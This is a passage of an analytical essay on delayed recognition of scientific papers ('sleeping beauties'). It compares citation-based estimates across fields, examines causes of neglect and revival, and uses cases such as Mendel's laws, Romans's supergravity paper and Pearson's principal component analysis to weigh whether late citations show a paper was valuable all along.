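Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a far higher share in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*. They took 733,648 physics records from 1892 to 2011, measured delay with B, and estimated each paper's eventual impact with a model that predicts its lifetime citations. They found that recognition was significantly delayed for 33.42% of highly cited papers, but rarely for those with few citations. If a third of the best physics was neglected at first, the problem would be much more common than the medical figure of 0.7% suggests.

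Most of the gap probably comes from the definition. Tao and colleagues do not say how high B had to be for a delay to count as significant, so we can't convert their figure of a third into a number of quiet years. B also measures how late a paper's citations come relative to its own peak, not how few it had at the start. A paper might get 2, 5, 8, 11 and 15 citations in its first five years, then 20, 27, 37, 52, 72 and 100 in the next six. Its B would be about 11 because its citations grow faster and faster, but no evaluator would overlook a paper with 41 citations in its first five years.

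B increases with the height of the citation peak, so its strong association with high impact is partly built into the measure. This also helps explain why papers with few citations rarely looked delayed. The dataset also includes very old papers, and a century of growth in the literature has raised their B.

Dey and colleagues' results for computer science fall in between. A quarter of their sleeping beauties had 100 or more citations, compared with less than 11% of all the papers they examined. It follows that at least 6% of the papers with 100 or more citations were sleeping beauties by their test, which requires ten years below a fifth of the paper's peak. That is a real delay, but popular papers can show it without having been obscure. The estimates of 0.7%, 6% and 33% are therefore higher when the definition allows more early attention, although the fields differ too.

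The figures close to 1% are the better estimate of how often a future hit would have had almost no citations after five years. The 33% is better evidence for a weaker claim, that a good deal of successful physics gained its following slowly. Tao and colleagues conclude that "most high-impact research faces delayed recognition", which doesn't follow from a figure of 33%.

### Physics, chemistry, engineering and medicine

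A fair comparison between fields requires the same test and a known denominator for each. Van Raan's 2015 study met both conditions for three broad fields, and one of his settings for physics matches the one he and Winnink used in medicine. In each row below, a quiet paper averaged at most one citation a year during the sleep, and it woke if it averaged at least five a year during the awakening.

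| Field | Sleep and awakening | Quiet papers | Woke | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 5 years, 5 years | 4,286,654 | 5,247 | 1 in 820 |
| Physics | 5 years, 5 years | 2,051,175 | 2,355 | 1 in 870 |
| Physics | 10 years, 10 years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Engineering and computer science | 10 years, 10 years | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Chemistry | 10 years, 10 years | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,400 |

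These differences are small. Physics and medicine have nearly equal rates, and a quiet physics paper was only 1.7 times as likely to wake as a quiet chemistry paper. Different citation habits may explain part of that ratio, because the test uses the same raw citation thresholds for every field.

Sleeping beauties are often applied work, unlike Romans's supergravity paper. Van Raan classed about half of the 389 physics cases as application-oriented because they fell into at least one applied field, such as applied physics, materials science or meteorology. In his first results for chemistry, the figure was 70%. Within physics, general physics journals had the most cases (85), followed by applied physics (53), condensed matter (44), and particles and fields (42), but he gives no totals for these subfields, so their rates of delay can't be compared. None of the 389 papers had more than ten authors,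 so none came from the huge collaborations of experimental particle physics.

Ke and colleagues took the 0.1% of papers with the highest B and calculated what fraction belonged to each subject category. Subfields of physics, chemistry and mathematics had the largest shares, and general medicine, surgery and statistics also ranked high. They say some disciplines produce top sleeping beauties "at higher rates", but the ranking doesn't account for the number of papers in each field, so a large field can lead the list with an ordinary rate. Van Raan's figures for physics and chemistry are a better guide to how likely a paper in those fields is to be a sleeping beauty.

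The ranking is still useful for locating the extreme cases. Of the 15 papers with the highest B, seven are in chemistry, five in physics, two in statistics and one in metallurgy. Multidisciplinary journals, which include *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, came third in the ranking. Publication in a famous journal evidently doesn't guarantee prompt citations, although B may favour such journals because their papers can reach high citation peaks.

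### Mathematics, statistics and psychology

Mathematics may have a higher rate of delayed recognition. Seven of Glänzel and colleagues' 60 delayed papers were in mathematics, 13 in physics and seven in engineering, and they found these shares strikingly high compared with each field's share of the database. The life sciences had more cases, 43% of the total, but they also make up much more of the literature. Seven papers is a small sample, and mathematics papers generally gather citations slowly, so some of these may have been only a little slower than others in the field.

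Sorting papers by journal probably also hides some mathematical work. Glänzel and colleagues looked closely at 15 of the delayed papers and noticed that many were mathematical, numerical or statistical work published in journals of other fields. One was Jens Feder's 1980 model of how proteins stick to solid surfaces. A table of fields would list it under biology because it appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, but many of its later citations came from physics.

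Statistics had not stood out as a source of sleeping beauties before Ke and colleagues' study, whose top 15 includes two statistics papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, an origin of principal component analysis, woke in 2002. Edwin Wilson's 1927 paper on estimating a proportion from a sample woke in 1999. The original papers on Fisher's exact test and Kendall's rank correlation also have high scores. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) uses a more recent paper as its example of a sleeping beauty, Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the Lasso, a method for choosing which variables to keep in a statistical model. These examples don't show how common sleeping beauties are in statistics as a whole.

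Psychology has the lowest figure of any field. Ho and Hartley, in *Sleeping Beauties in Psychology*, found three sleeping beauties among 303,255 documents, or 0.1 per 10,000. These were John Ridley Stroop's 1935 paper on interference in naming colours, Abraham Maslow's 1943 paper on his theory of motivation and Herbert Simon's 1956 paper on rational choice. All three are now among the best-known papers in the subject, and each had between 1,184 and 7,518 citations by the end of 2015.

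The three sleeping papers Ho and Hartley found don't show that psychology recognises good work unusually fast. Ho and Hartley give no numerical threshold, but the papers slept for 23, 29 and 32 years at almost exactly two citations a year. Famous papers with sleeps that long are much rarer than van Raan's five-year sleepers, and a search that finds only the former can't be compared directly with his. They also used the psychology category of the Science Citation Index Expanded, and much psychology is indexed elsewhere.

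### Computer science and artificial intelligence

Within computer science, Dey and colleagues found that algorithms and theory, together with scientific computing, accounted for more than half of the sleeping beauties, and for half of the 518 papers that woke more than 30 years after publication. Artificial intelligence and natural language processing contributed another 22% of all sleeping beauties. Algorithms, theory and scientific computing also had the highest fraction of papers that became sleeping beauties. Information retrieval had few cases but a higher rate than many larger subfields.

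Hu, Chen and Cui (2023) looked for sleeping beauties in artificial intelligence in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*. They collected 524,599 papers from 1990 to 2010 and kept the most cited 1%, or 5,245 papers. They then compared the shape of each paper's citation history with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, which took 65 years to begin attracting attention. Their method stretches or compresses the time axis so that similar shapes match even if one unfolds faster. Labelling the closest 1% as sleeping beauties gives 52 papers, and labelling the closest 5% gives 262. As with a cutoff at the top 1% of B, the chosen percentage fixes these counts in advance, so they don't measure how often highly cited AI papers go through a long sleep.

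## Why papers are overlooked and what brings them back

Scientists usually explain a paper's neglect in one of four ways: the idea was too far from what others knew, people resisted it, the paper appeared where the right readers wouldn't find it, or nobody yet had the tools or data to make it useful. Most of the evidence comes from accounts of single cases, told after the paper became famous. Citation records help mainly by showing who cited the paper once it drew attention, and when.

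### Ideas ahead of their time

Stent argued that scientists overlook a discovery when no simple chain of reasoning connects it to accepted knowledge, because they can't use it. It is hard to tell how many sleeping beauties fit this explanation. Van Raan considered testing it in physics by mapping the concepts in his 389 sleeping beauties and in all the physics papers from the same years, then seeing how far apart the two sets were. He gave up the idea as too cumbersome, because the topics of a few hundred papers disappeared among all the others.

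Neglected physics papers cluster by topic, which is some indirect evidence for Stent's account. When Ke and colleagues ranked papers in the American Physical Society's journals by B, the top papers fell into a few broad topics, and those on the same topic had remarkably similar citation histories. If each paper had gone unnoticed for its own reasons, such as a dull title, they would probably have woken at different times. Van Raan found that many of his theoretical cases, on supergravity, string theory and dark matter, cite the same earlier work. Some also share authors. Alan Kostelecký and Stuart Samuel wrote six together, and Romans wrote five. So physicists seem to have neglected whole lines of research as well as individual papers. But they can also neglect a topic they understand well because it is out of fashion.

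One of the top physics cases is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Ke and colleagues date its awakening to 1994 and take it as a sign that a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when famous scientists introduce it. It's an odd example of inattention, though, because Niels Bohr published a reply within months and physicists argued about the paper for decades. Few people needed to cite it in their own work until quantum information research took off.

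### Resistance and obscurity

In a classic 1961 article in *Science*, the sociologist Bernard Barber argued that scientists' existing theories, preferred methods and deference to professional standing can make them resist discoveries. One of his examples was a paper by Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association without Rayleigh's name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

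Zhao and colleagues mention resistance to new ideas as one proposed reason for delayed recognition. Citation counts aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because a paper that readers dismissed can have the same citation record as one that nobody read.

Most of the sleeping beauties in van Raan's physics set did not come from obscure authors in obscure journals, which suggests that low status is not the main cause of neglect. Of these papers, 38% have an author in the United States. MIT has the most of any institution (11), followed by Cambridge (8). The journals with the most cases include *Physics Letters B* and *Physical Review Letters*, which physicists do read. The spread over countries is close to that of scientific publications in general. Van Raan makes no such comparison for institutions, and MIT publishes a great many papers, so prestige might still protect a paper to some extent.

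Some papers may get few citations because researchers cite a companion paper instead. In 1992 Peter D'Eath and Philip Payne published three consecutive papers in the same journal volume on gravitational radiation from colliding black holes. Only the second and third are sleeping beauties. Van Raan thinks researchers most probably cited the first paper and left out the other two as superfluous, in which case they hadn't overlooked them.

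### The wrong field or the wrong language

Citation data offer little support for the idea that papers are overlooked because of their language. Of the 15 papers with the highest B, 14 appeared in British or American journals and only Freundlich's appeared in a German-language one. This is a weak test, since Web of Science covers mostly English-language journals, but it shows that a paper published in English can sleep for 50 years or more.

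There is more evidence about fields. Ke and colleagues measured the share of each paper's citations that came from journals outside its own subject category. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% drew at least 75% of their citations from other categories. Papers with lower scores drew clearly less from outside. Four of the top 15 appeared in *Physical Review*. The one by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen also ranks near the top when only citations from the American Physical Society's journals are counted. The other three, on measuring particle size with X-rays, on systems of many electrons and on how liquids flow through narrow channels, do not, because their later citations came mostly from other journals.

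This finding shows which fields eventually used the papers, but it doesn't necessarily show that the papers appeared in the wrong place. Most of a sleeping beauty's citations come after its awakening, so the 75% mostly describes that period. We can't tell from it whether chemists or engineers would have used the paper in its first decade if someone had shown it to them. The categories are also so narrow that applied physics and condensed matter are separate, so a citation from "another field" may have come from a closely related one.

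### Missing tools and data

Van Raan took the ten most cited of his physics cases from 1992 to 1994 and noted what had made each one important. In nearly every case it was a later development outside the researchers' control. Seven of the ten cases are in this table.

| Published | Subject | Later development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Light in tapered optical fibres | Fibres at the nanometre scale |
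| 1992 | Small particles in turbulent flow | Medical uses of colloids; study of airflow in the lungs |
| 1993 | Quantum random walks | Quantum computers |
| 1993 | Instability in collisions of heavy ions | Evidence for a new state of matter, announced by CERN in 2000 |
| 1994 | A particle that could make up dark matter | Stronger evidence that dark matter exists |
| 1994 | Electrons in a honeycomb lattice | Graphene |
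| 1994 | Silicon in atom-thin sheets | Graphene and silicene |

Van Raan supplied these reasons himself, after the fact, and planned to interview the citing authors next. One could easily find such a reason for any paper that became popular, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

The 15 most extreme cases, those with the highest B, were published between 1901 and 1958, but 12 of them woke between 1995 and 2007. Many of the 12 are about how liquids wet surfaces, or how to make gold particles, stabilise emulsions or measure tiny grains. Nanotechnology researchers need all of this knowledge, so the rise of their field is a likely common cause. Some of the bunching, though, arises because the number of papers that could cite them kept growing, which favours recent peaks.

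### Three awakenings and their princes

Bibliometricians usually call a paper a prince if it cites the sleeping paper after a long period of neglect, is itself at least fairly well cited, and is often cited together with the sleeping paper. Dey and colleagues turned this into a rule that a computer can apply. Among the papers that cite the sleeping one within three years before or after its awakening, they pick the one that later papers most often cite alongside it.

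The rule identifies a prince for almost any paper cited around the right time. That prince can even be a paper published three years after the awakening, too late to have caused it. Because famous papers collect more joint citations, the rule also tends to select the most successful paper in a wave of research over the one that began the wave. It is a reasonable way to identify which research revived a paper, but it can't establish that a single citation did so.

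Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a university karate club best fits the idea of a paper woken by a prince. Zachary, an anthropologist, recorded the friendships among the club's 34 members and used them to explain how the club split in two after a dispute. According to Ke and colleagues, the paper went essentially unnoticed for about 30 years. In 2002, Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a method for finding communities in networks and tested it on the karate club. The club made a good test because researchers already knew which side each member had joined. Other network scientists adopted it as a standard benchmark, and they were much more interested in Zachary's data than in his theory of how groups break up.

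William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide has the second-highest B of all, 10,769, and woke in 2007. The cause is clear, though it isn't clear which paper was the prince. In 2004, Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues reported isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling layers off graphite with adhesive tape. Tape yields only small flakes, so chemists who wanted larger quantities oxidised graphite, separated the layers in liquid and then removed much of the oxygen. The 1958 recipe was a convenient way to do the first step. Geim and Novoselov created the demand for it without needing it themselves, and many groups of chemists took it up within a few years, so the awakening need not be explained by a single citation.

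Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index, the ancestor of Web of Science, slept for more than 40 years. Dey and colleagues credit its awakening to a citation in Jon Kleinberg's 1999 paper on ranking web pages by the links between them, which are much like citations. Ke and colleagues describe a less direct route, in which Garfield's later articles revived the 1955 paper after being cited by Kleinberg and by Per Seglen, a critic of the journal impact factor.

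Most of the new readers who cited Garfield after 2000 seem to have been arguing about how to evaluate journals, which was Seglen's subject, rather than about web search, which was Kleinberg's. Ke and colleagues compared the titles of citing papers before and after that year and found that the main change was the appearance of the words "impact factor". Web search may still have helped to wake the paper. Of the three Garfield articles that later authors most often cited with the 1955 paper, only the one from 1999 came at the right time to have prompted the revival. The other two appeared in 1972, when nothing happened, and in 2006, when the revival was well under way.

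Van Raan concludes that an awakening is mostly not the work of one prince and often reflects a development that was already "in the air". For example, a 1988 paper by Dennis Dieks woke ten years later, when six papers cited it in the same year. Even Romans's paper may not have had just one prince. Polchinski's citation is dated 1995, but that volume of the journal came out in 1996, and 11 other papers cited Romans that year. They may have followed Polchinski's lead or responded to the same advances in string theory.

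Authors can also help to wake their own papers. The "prince" that drew attention to John McDonald's 1994 paper on dark matter was fairly clearly a 2001 paper by Burgess and colleagues. McDonald began citing his own paper again a year later, but researchers who cited Burgess took several more years to start citing him as well. In 2007, when citations were already rising, he posted the old paper on a preprint server and wrote in a note that it contained the first detailed analysis of the subject.

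### Methods that spread and methods that stay at home

Dey and colleagues found that sleeping beauties in computer science usually contribute a general method, model or algorithm. Such a paper can revive because someone in its own subfield extends the method, or because people in other subfields find a use for it. To distinguish these cases, Dey and colleagues measured how evenly each paper's citations after its awakening were spread over 24 subfields, and looked at the 77 papers with the most even spread and the 77 with the least.

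Most of the 5,086 sleeping beauties drew citations from five to seven subfields. Some were cited in only one. More than three-quarters of these were on natural language and speech, probably because later researchers improved the methods until they became popular there. Others drew citations from 20 or more subfields. These were mostly in scientific computing or algorithms and theory, and included methods for optimising graphs and for calculating Fourier series, which break a signal into simple waves.

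A paper can wake up without finding readers in another discipline, although Ke and colleagues' most extreme cases mostly did find them. The two results are compatible because a paper needs a very large late peak in citations to reach the top 1,000 of all science, and a method that many fields can use is more likely to have one. Dey and colleagues also searched only the computer science literature, so a paper on speech that looks confined to its subfield might have had readers in linguistics.

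### Applied work and patents

Some of the later uses are commercial. About half of the physics sleeping beauties van Raan studied are application-oriented, and he calls such papers potential "sleeping innovations". In engineering and computer science, he counts every case as applied by definition. He doesn't give the share of applied papers in physics as a whole, so the finding doesn't show whether applied papers are more likely than others to be sleeping beauties. It does count against the common picture of sleeping beauties as exotic pure theory.

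Pure and applied work can also be hard to tell apart. Kyozaburo Takeda and Kenji Shiraishi's 1994 paper on thin sheets of silicon is theoretical and appeared in a basic physics journal, but both authors worked for the telephone company NTT. The paper slept for 15 years, until a 2009 paper on the same kind of material drew attention to it. The material is now called silicene, and engineers built a transistor from it in 2015.

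Patents can also cite scientific papers, so inventors may notice some papers before scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink checked this for their 5,247 medical papers with a five-year sleep. Patents had cited 663 of them (12.6%) by the end of the study, and 313 (6.0%) while they were still asleep. For the great majority of medical sleeping beauties, there is no sign that inventors noticed them before scientists did.

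Among the papers that patents cited, the share with a patent citation during the sleeping period rose from about 25% in the 1980s to between 70% and 80% in the 2000s. Part of this increase comes from the cutoff date. The patent records ended in 2016, so a paper from 1982 had more than 30 years to receive its first patent citation, while a paper from 2006 had only ten. Recent papers first cited by a patent after 2016 are missing from the total, which makes early citations look more common than they are.

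A fairer comparison uses only each paper's first ten years. For the 1980s, about half of the patent-cited papers were first cited by a patent within ten years and a quarter within five, so about half of those cited in their first decade were cited in the first five years. For the 2000s, the figure is still 70% to 80%, because nearly all the first citations in the records came within ten years. Inventors do seem to be citing these papers sooner, but the share cited within five years rose to about three-quarters from about half, not from a quarter.

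Patents also may not have been the first to cite these papers, since the test allows up to five scientific citations in the first five years. Patent examiners add some of the references in patents, and a reference doesn't necessarily mean that the invention was based on the paper. Van Raan and Winnink warn against concluding that inventors are becoming more likely than scientists to wake a paper. They found that, on average, scientific citations rise slowly during the sleeping period before they surge, so they are already increasing by the time patents cite the papers.

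Scientific citations can also start rising before any patent cites a paper. A 1985 paper by David Matthews and colleagues gave a way to estimate insulin resistance from fasting levels of glucose and insulin. No patent cited it until 2001, when its scientific citations were already rising. It has drawn more than 1,000 citations a year since 2008.

### Why simple models of citation miss these histories

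Researchers can also investigate causes by modeling how citations grow. If a simple rule in such a model produces sleeping beauties, we may not need a special explanation for each one.

Chance alone doesn't come close to explaining the most extreme cases of delayed recognition. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled physics citations at random, no paper had a B above 30, compared with 1,722 for Zener's 1951 paper. A random citation can go to any earlier paper, so as the number of papers grows, each old paper's share shrinks and its citations fade with age. Citations to Zener's paper instead took off in 1994.

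The rich-get-richer rule, or preferential attachment, does no better. It gives papers new citations in proportion to those they already have, so a paper with two citations is a hundred times less likely to get the next one than a paper with 200, and the rule includes nothing that would change this forty years later. In the simulation, citations to the would-be sleeping beauties rose slowly and stayed low, because still older papers had a head start. Adding an ageing effect, which makes papers less attractive as they get older, makes a late revival even harder. Giving each paper a fixed level of quality doesn't obviously help either, since a very good paper should do well from the beginning.

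Ke and colleagues went further and said that all existing models favour papers with an early lead. At least two models are exceptions. One is in *Stochastic dynamical model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (2012), where each citation makes further citations more likely for a while, so a chance burst can set off a longer run. In the article's words, the model gives sleeping beauties "a fair share of citations". It explains how an awakening can grow once it has begun, but treats the start as random.

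*A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references at random. One of its simulated citation histories looks like that of a paper that followed a trend and was forgotten, and another looks like that of an important discovery that scientists took ten years to appreciate. A ten-year sleep can evidently happen by chance, which is a good reason to be wary of stories about neglected genius. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Zener's paper, which slept for more than forty years.

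Earlier models of citation mostly treat each paper in isolation, with its own age, quality and citation count, and they produce too few sleeping beauties. Kojaku, Mahari and colleagues (2025), in *Community-centric modeling of citation dynamics explains collective citation patterns*, add the communities of researchers who do the citing. Authors tend to cite work close to their own subject, and the subjects that communities work on shift over time. Few researchers may be working near a paper's subject when it comes out, and many may be thirty years later.

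When Kojaku and colleagues removed the term for a paper's quality from the model, delayed recognition still appeared, so the model can produce it without assuming that some overlooked papers are exceptionally good. This doesn't settle whether real sleeping beauties were valuable all along. Adding an ageing effect reduced delayed recognition, as one would expect if old papers lose their appeal however close a community moves to them. These results don't prove that delayed recognition arises this way in practice, but the model fits the cases well. Network scientists moved towards Zachary's karate club, and chemists moved towards Hummers and Offeman's recipe.

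### What someone could have known at the time

If a paper is overlooked because it is in the wrong journal or because scientists resist it for bad reasons, a well-read person could in principle find it and tell the right people. That wouldn't be enough for a paper that needs a research community that doesn't exist yet or an instrument that nobody has built. The most extreme cases seem to depend heavily on later developments of this kind. A physicist who read Takeda and Shiraishi's paper in 1995 could have checked the calculations and found them sound, but graphene wasn't isolated until 2004, and the paper that brought attention to theirs didn't appear until 2009.

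## Whether late citations show that a paper was valuable all along

A late burst of citations directly shows only that a paper got attention from many authors. The case against impact scrutiny treats it as proof that the paper was valuable from the start, but some of those authors may only have wanted to credit whoever had an idea first. If others built on the paper, it was also useful, but it may still not have been necessary, because someone else might soon have produced the same result.

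Necessity is the hardest of these to judge because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had written the paper. The best evidence comes from rediscovery. If a later scientist reached the same result without knowing about the paper, the result did not depend on it.

### Romans and Polchinski

Romans's paper was not necessary for the discovery that woke it. In 1995 Polchinski's *Dirichlet-Branes and Ramond-Ramond Charges* showed that D-branes, surfaces on which open strings can end, are the carriers string theory needed for one kind of charge. This main result doesn't use Romans's work. Near the end of the paper, Polchinski pointed out a field in one version of the theory that nobody had noted before. The field was easy to miss because it has no waves, but a constant value of it gives empty space an energy. Polchinski wrote that Romans had "partially anticipated" this by finding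 the corresponding theory of gravity, and he thanked Andy Strominger for telling him about Romans's paper. Van Raan, who had comments from both Romans and Polchinski, thinks Strominger probably remembered the paper because it came from their own institute in Santa Barbara.

The paper was useful, though. Within weeks, Bergshoeff, Green and colleagues, in *The IIA super-eightbrane*, rewrote Romans's equations to include Polchinski's field and found solutions that they proposed as a description of one type of D-brane. Without Romans's work, they would have had to build the theory themselves. Physicists still work with it. *Worldsheet description of a massive type IIA superstring in 10D* (2023) presents a first step towards a full string theory that matches Romans's theory of gravity.

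It is less clear that the paper was useful in 1986. Bergshoeff and colleagues point out that ordinary flat spacetime is not a solution of Romans's equations. Neither is flat four-dimensional spacetime combined with a Calabi-Yau space, the kind of shape many string theorists of the 1980s hoped would hide the six extra dimensions. Romans found other solutions, but none kept any of the theory's supersymmetry. It was therefore reasonable for a physicist to put the paper aside in 1986, and much of its value seems to have come later, with D-branes.

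### How independently botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws

In the usual account, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each found Mendel's laws independently and then came across his paper. If that is right, genetics could have begun in 1900 without Mendel. Evidence that the three had instead learned from his paper makes it look more necessary.

Correns recalled that the explanation of his pea crosses came to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning in the autumn of 1899, and that he read Mendel a few weeks later. But Rheinberger (1995), in *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?*, published a page of Correns's notes on Mendel dated 16 April 1896, when the crosses were just starting. The page includes Mendel's ratio of three plants with the dominant character to one with the recessive. Rheinberger thinks Correns did not see the ratio's significance and may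 have forgotten it. Correns was then studying how pollen affects the seeds of the plant that receives it, and he seems to have read Mendel mainly for what he said about seeds. Rheinberger left open whether this early reading influenced Correns's later work.

De Vries seems to have taken his three-to-one ratio from Mendel, but we can't tell when. According to Moore, in *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel’s Work*, de Vries first described the second generation of one cross as two-thirds hairy plants and one-third hairless. In 1900 he gave the proportions as three-quarters and one-quarter, although his actual counts were 99 and 54, which is closer to two to one. He also replaced his own terms, "active" and "latent", with Mendel's "dominant" and "recessive". Moore writes that de Vries learned of Mendel's paper in 1892 from a bibliography by the American botanist Liberty Hyde Bailey, but in the letter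 Moore quotes, de Vries told Bailey only that he had found the reference "some years afterwards". Tschermak had both of the other botanists' papers before he wrote his own, and Moore argues that he never understood the ratio.

Historians have not settled the matter. Zevenhuizen (2021), in *Recognizing Mendel*, describes decades of thorough study "with various outcomes". But other evidence suggests someone would have found the laws before long. Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, lists breeders and biologists who had seen parts of the same pattern. In the 1890s Georg von Guaita crossed white mice with Japanese "waltzing" mice, which move in circles. None of the first generation waltzed, and in the second he counted 36 normal mice and 8 waltzers. Wilhelm Rimpau saw similar results in cereals, but not consistently enough to call them a rule.

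None of these researchers had Mendel's explanation, and Gliboff thinks Mendel stood out because others could extend his system to awkward cases. Mendel had suggested, for example, that several factors might jointly determine the colour of bean flowers. His readers in 1900 therefore gained a research programme as well as a ratio. They might have worked out such a programme themselves, but probably not at once.

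Moore is more dismissive, arguing that Mendel's paper announced no major findings and became famous mainly because Correns wanted to deny de Vries the credit. The rivalry may well explain how quickly Mendel became famous. Correns received de Vries's paper on 21 April 1900 and mailed his own the next day, with Mendel's name in the title. Moore's claim that there was no major finding is harder to accept. Müller-Wille (2018) reports in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* that Correns could quote Mendel's statement that hybrids produce egg and pollen cells of every constant type in equal numbers, which is a substantial part of what biologists now teach as Mendel's laws.

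Mendel's first readers may have had good reason not to regard his paper as a breakthrough. Gliboff argues that they knew of too many exceptions. Some hybrids bred true instead of splitting into the parental types, including the hawkweeds in Mendel's second paper on hybrids. Later readers also saw things in the first paper that earlier ones had no reason to look for. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded in 1936 that each generation perhaps found in it "only what it expected to find".

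### Pearson, Hummers and Garfield

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper is an early account of principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements with a few combined ones. By Ke and colleagues' measure, the paper's awakening year was 2002. According to Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science*, the paper took more than a century "to get any attention at all", but a paper can have readers and citations long before its awakening year.

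More importantly, the method was available long before 2002. The statistician Harold Hotelling developed it again in the 1930s and named it, and later users could learn it from textbooks or run it with standard software. Many who cite Pearson today are probably crediting the origin of a tool they learned elsewhere. Their citations are good evidence that the method is valuable, but they don't show that overlooking Pearson's paper held science back for a century.

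Hummers and Offeman's paper was more clearly useful, because graphene chemists followed its recipe. Without it, they could still have made graphite oxide by older methods, though these were slower and more dangerous.

Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition got much of its late attention through van Raan's article on sleeping beauties. Mir and Ausloos found that 141 of the 187 citations the essay received after van Raan's article came out, about 75%, were from papers that also cite van Raan. They conclude that van Raan was the essay's prince, although he had not cited it. The 75% is weaker support than it looks, because most people who write about sleeping beauties would cite van Raan however they found Garfield's essay. The timing is better evidence, since citations to the essay picked up only after van Raan's article.

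Either way, van Raan's measurements did not depend on the essay. He needed a large database and a definition, and his article lists only three references, none of them to Garfield. Garfield had been writing about the subject for decades, so he may still have influenced van Raan indirectly. But the late citations mostly show that a field had formed around the topic and that its members wanted to acknowledge a pioneer.

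### Valuable work that citations miss

Citation counts can also make a valuable paper look unimportant. Once an idea becomes familiar, people use it without citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Few geneticists cite Mendel when they rely on his laws. Even Garfield often alluded to delayed recognition, and sometimes discussed it, without citing his own 1980 essay on the subject. Mir and Ausloos followed standard practice and did not count these mentions.

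The databases also missed some of the essay's formal citations. Mir and Ausloos found 45 in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar, so they had to combine all three.

Work that becomes useful late doesn't always become famous, either. After 1900, supporters and critics of Mendel searched the old breeding literature for evidence. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon wanted cases that contradicted Mendel's laws, while William Bateson, Mendel's chief champion in Britain, wanted cases that might extend them. Gliboff writes that they rediscovered many authors who had been at least as obscure as Mendel. Those authors' results became useful again decades after publication, but hardly anyone outside the history of genetics knows their names.

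The largest gap in the evidence is valuable papers that never get noticed. Studies can identify a sleeping beauty only by its later rise in citations, so they miss these papers. Ke and colleagues had records of 35.2 million papers in Web of Science but analysed only the 22.4 million with at least one citation. The other 12.8 million, or 36%, include papers that were too new to have been cited and no doubt many that deserved little notice, but nobody can tell from the citation data how many were good.

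The citation counts of sleeping beauties don't show how many other valuable papers were never recognized. If readers overlooked 200 valuable papers and half were later recognized, there would be 100 sleeping beauties. There would also be 100 if readers overlooked 10,000 and 1% were later recognized, and their citation counts would be the same. So the rarity of sleeping beauties doesn't prove Glänzel and Garfield's implied claim that science rarely neglects good work. It also doesn't prove that a large stock of neglected work exists.

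The same problem affects the idea that good work always resurfaces. Orosz and Vértessy (2021), in *What's in a name?*, write that rediscoveries attest to the significance of topics that "necessarily re-emerge". One of their examples is a structure in muscle cells that Emilio Veratti observed in 1902 and others rediscovered with electron microscopes in the 1960s. But a list of rediscoveries leaves out any important observation that nobody has made a second time.

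### What neglect can cost

Defenders of sleeping papers can reasonably reply that a paper can be valuable without being strictly necessary, because it may give people a result years before they would otherwise have had it. If they ignore it, they lose those years and may have to repeat the work. The rediscoveries of Romans's and Mendel's results don't refute this claim, and they help to estimate how many years a paper could save.

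Using a paper's awakening date to measure the loss from its neglect can greatly exaggerate that loss, because any delay ends by the time someone rediscovers the result. For principal component analysis, the delay was at most about thirty years, from Pearson to Hotelling, although Pearson's citations took off only after a century. The limit is nine years for Romans and 34 for Mendel.

The real delay may be shorter still, because early readers might not have been able to use the paper. In the 1880s, biologists made much of their progress on how cells reproduce, so a botanist who took Mendel seriously in 1866 would have lacked some of the knowledge that made his results convincing in 1900. But if Correns had understood his own notes in 1896, he might have published several years earlier.

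Romans's case is harder to judge. Polchinski and two colleagues had already described D-branes in 1989, and someone who knew Romans's theory might have asked what in string theory corresponded to it. But Polchinski recalled that after a 1995 talk, he and Michael Green both noticed a parallel between D-branes and the charged objects, and that "various mental blocks" kept them from taking the next step. Romans's paper might not have removed those blocks.

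An old paper can also save work after a rediscovery. In 1900, Bateson read Mendel's paper on the train to a lecture he was giving, and rewrote the lecture to feature Mendel. His wife compared it to having a long row to hoe and finding "a great part of it already done by someone else". Correns called it "an indifferent matter" for science whether people had found the laws anew or had read Mendel and repeated his experiments. He had a point, since either would have made the laws known and tested them, but people could have read Mendel and repeated his experiments decades earlier.

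Science may also lose the work a neglected author would have done next. Mendel had ideas for extending his laws but carried out few of them. Moore attributes this partly to a loss of confidence after the hawkweed experiments, so more readers might not have been enough to keep him going. Mir and Ausloos conjecture that a lack of appreciation contributed to Garfield's ten-year break from citing his 1980 essay.

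### What citation data can establish

Citation data show who cited a paper and when, and they can also prove a forecast wrong. Anyone who predicted in 1991 that physicists would never cite Romans's paper was wrong. That person may still have been right that nobody could do much with the paper at the time, but we can't tell from the later citations.

To find out whether a paper was useful, someone has to read the papers that cite it. Starting calculations from Romans's equations, as Bergshoeff and colleagues do, is very different from mentioning Pearson in a sentence on the history of a method, but a database usually counts each as one citation.

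Judging whether later work needed an earlier paper requires evidence of how the later work came about. For Romans, some of that evidence is in Polchinski's acknowledgements. For Mendel, it includes a page of notes that lay among Correns's experimental records for almost a century. Even with that page, we can't tell how much Correns remembered of Mendel when he thought of the explanation in 1899.

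## Whether overlooked papers can be identified early

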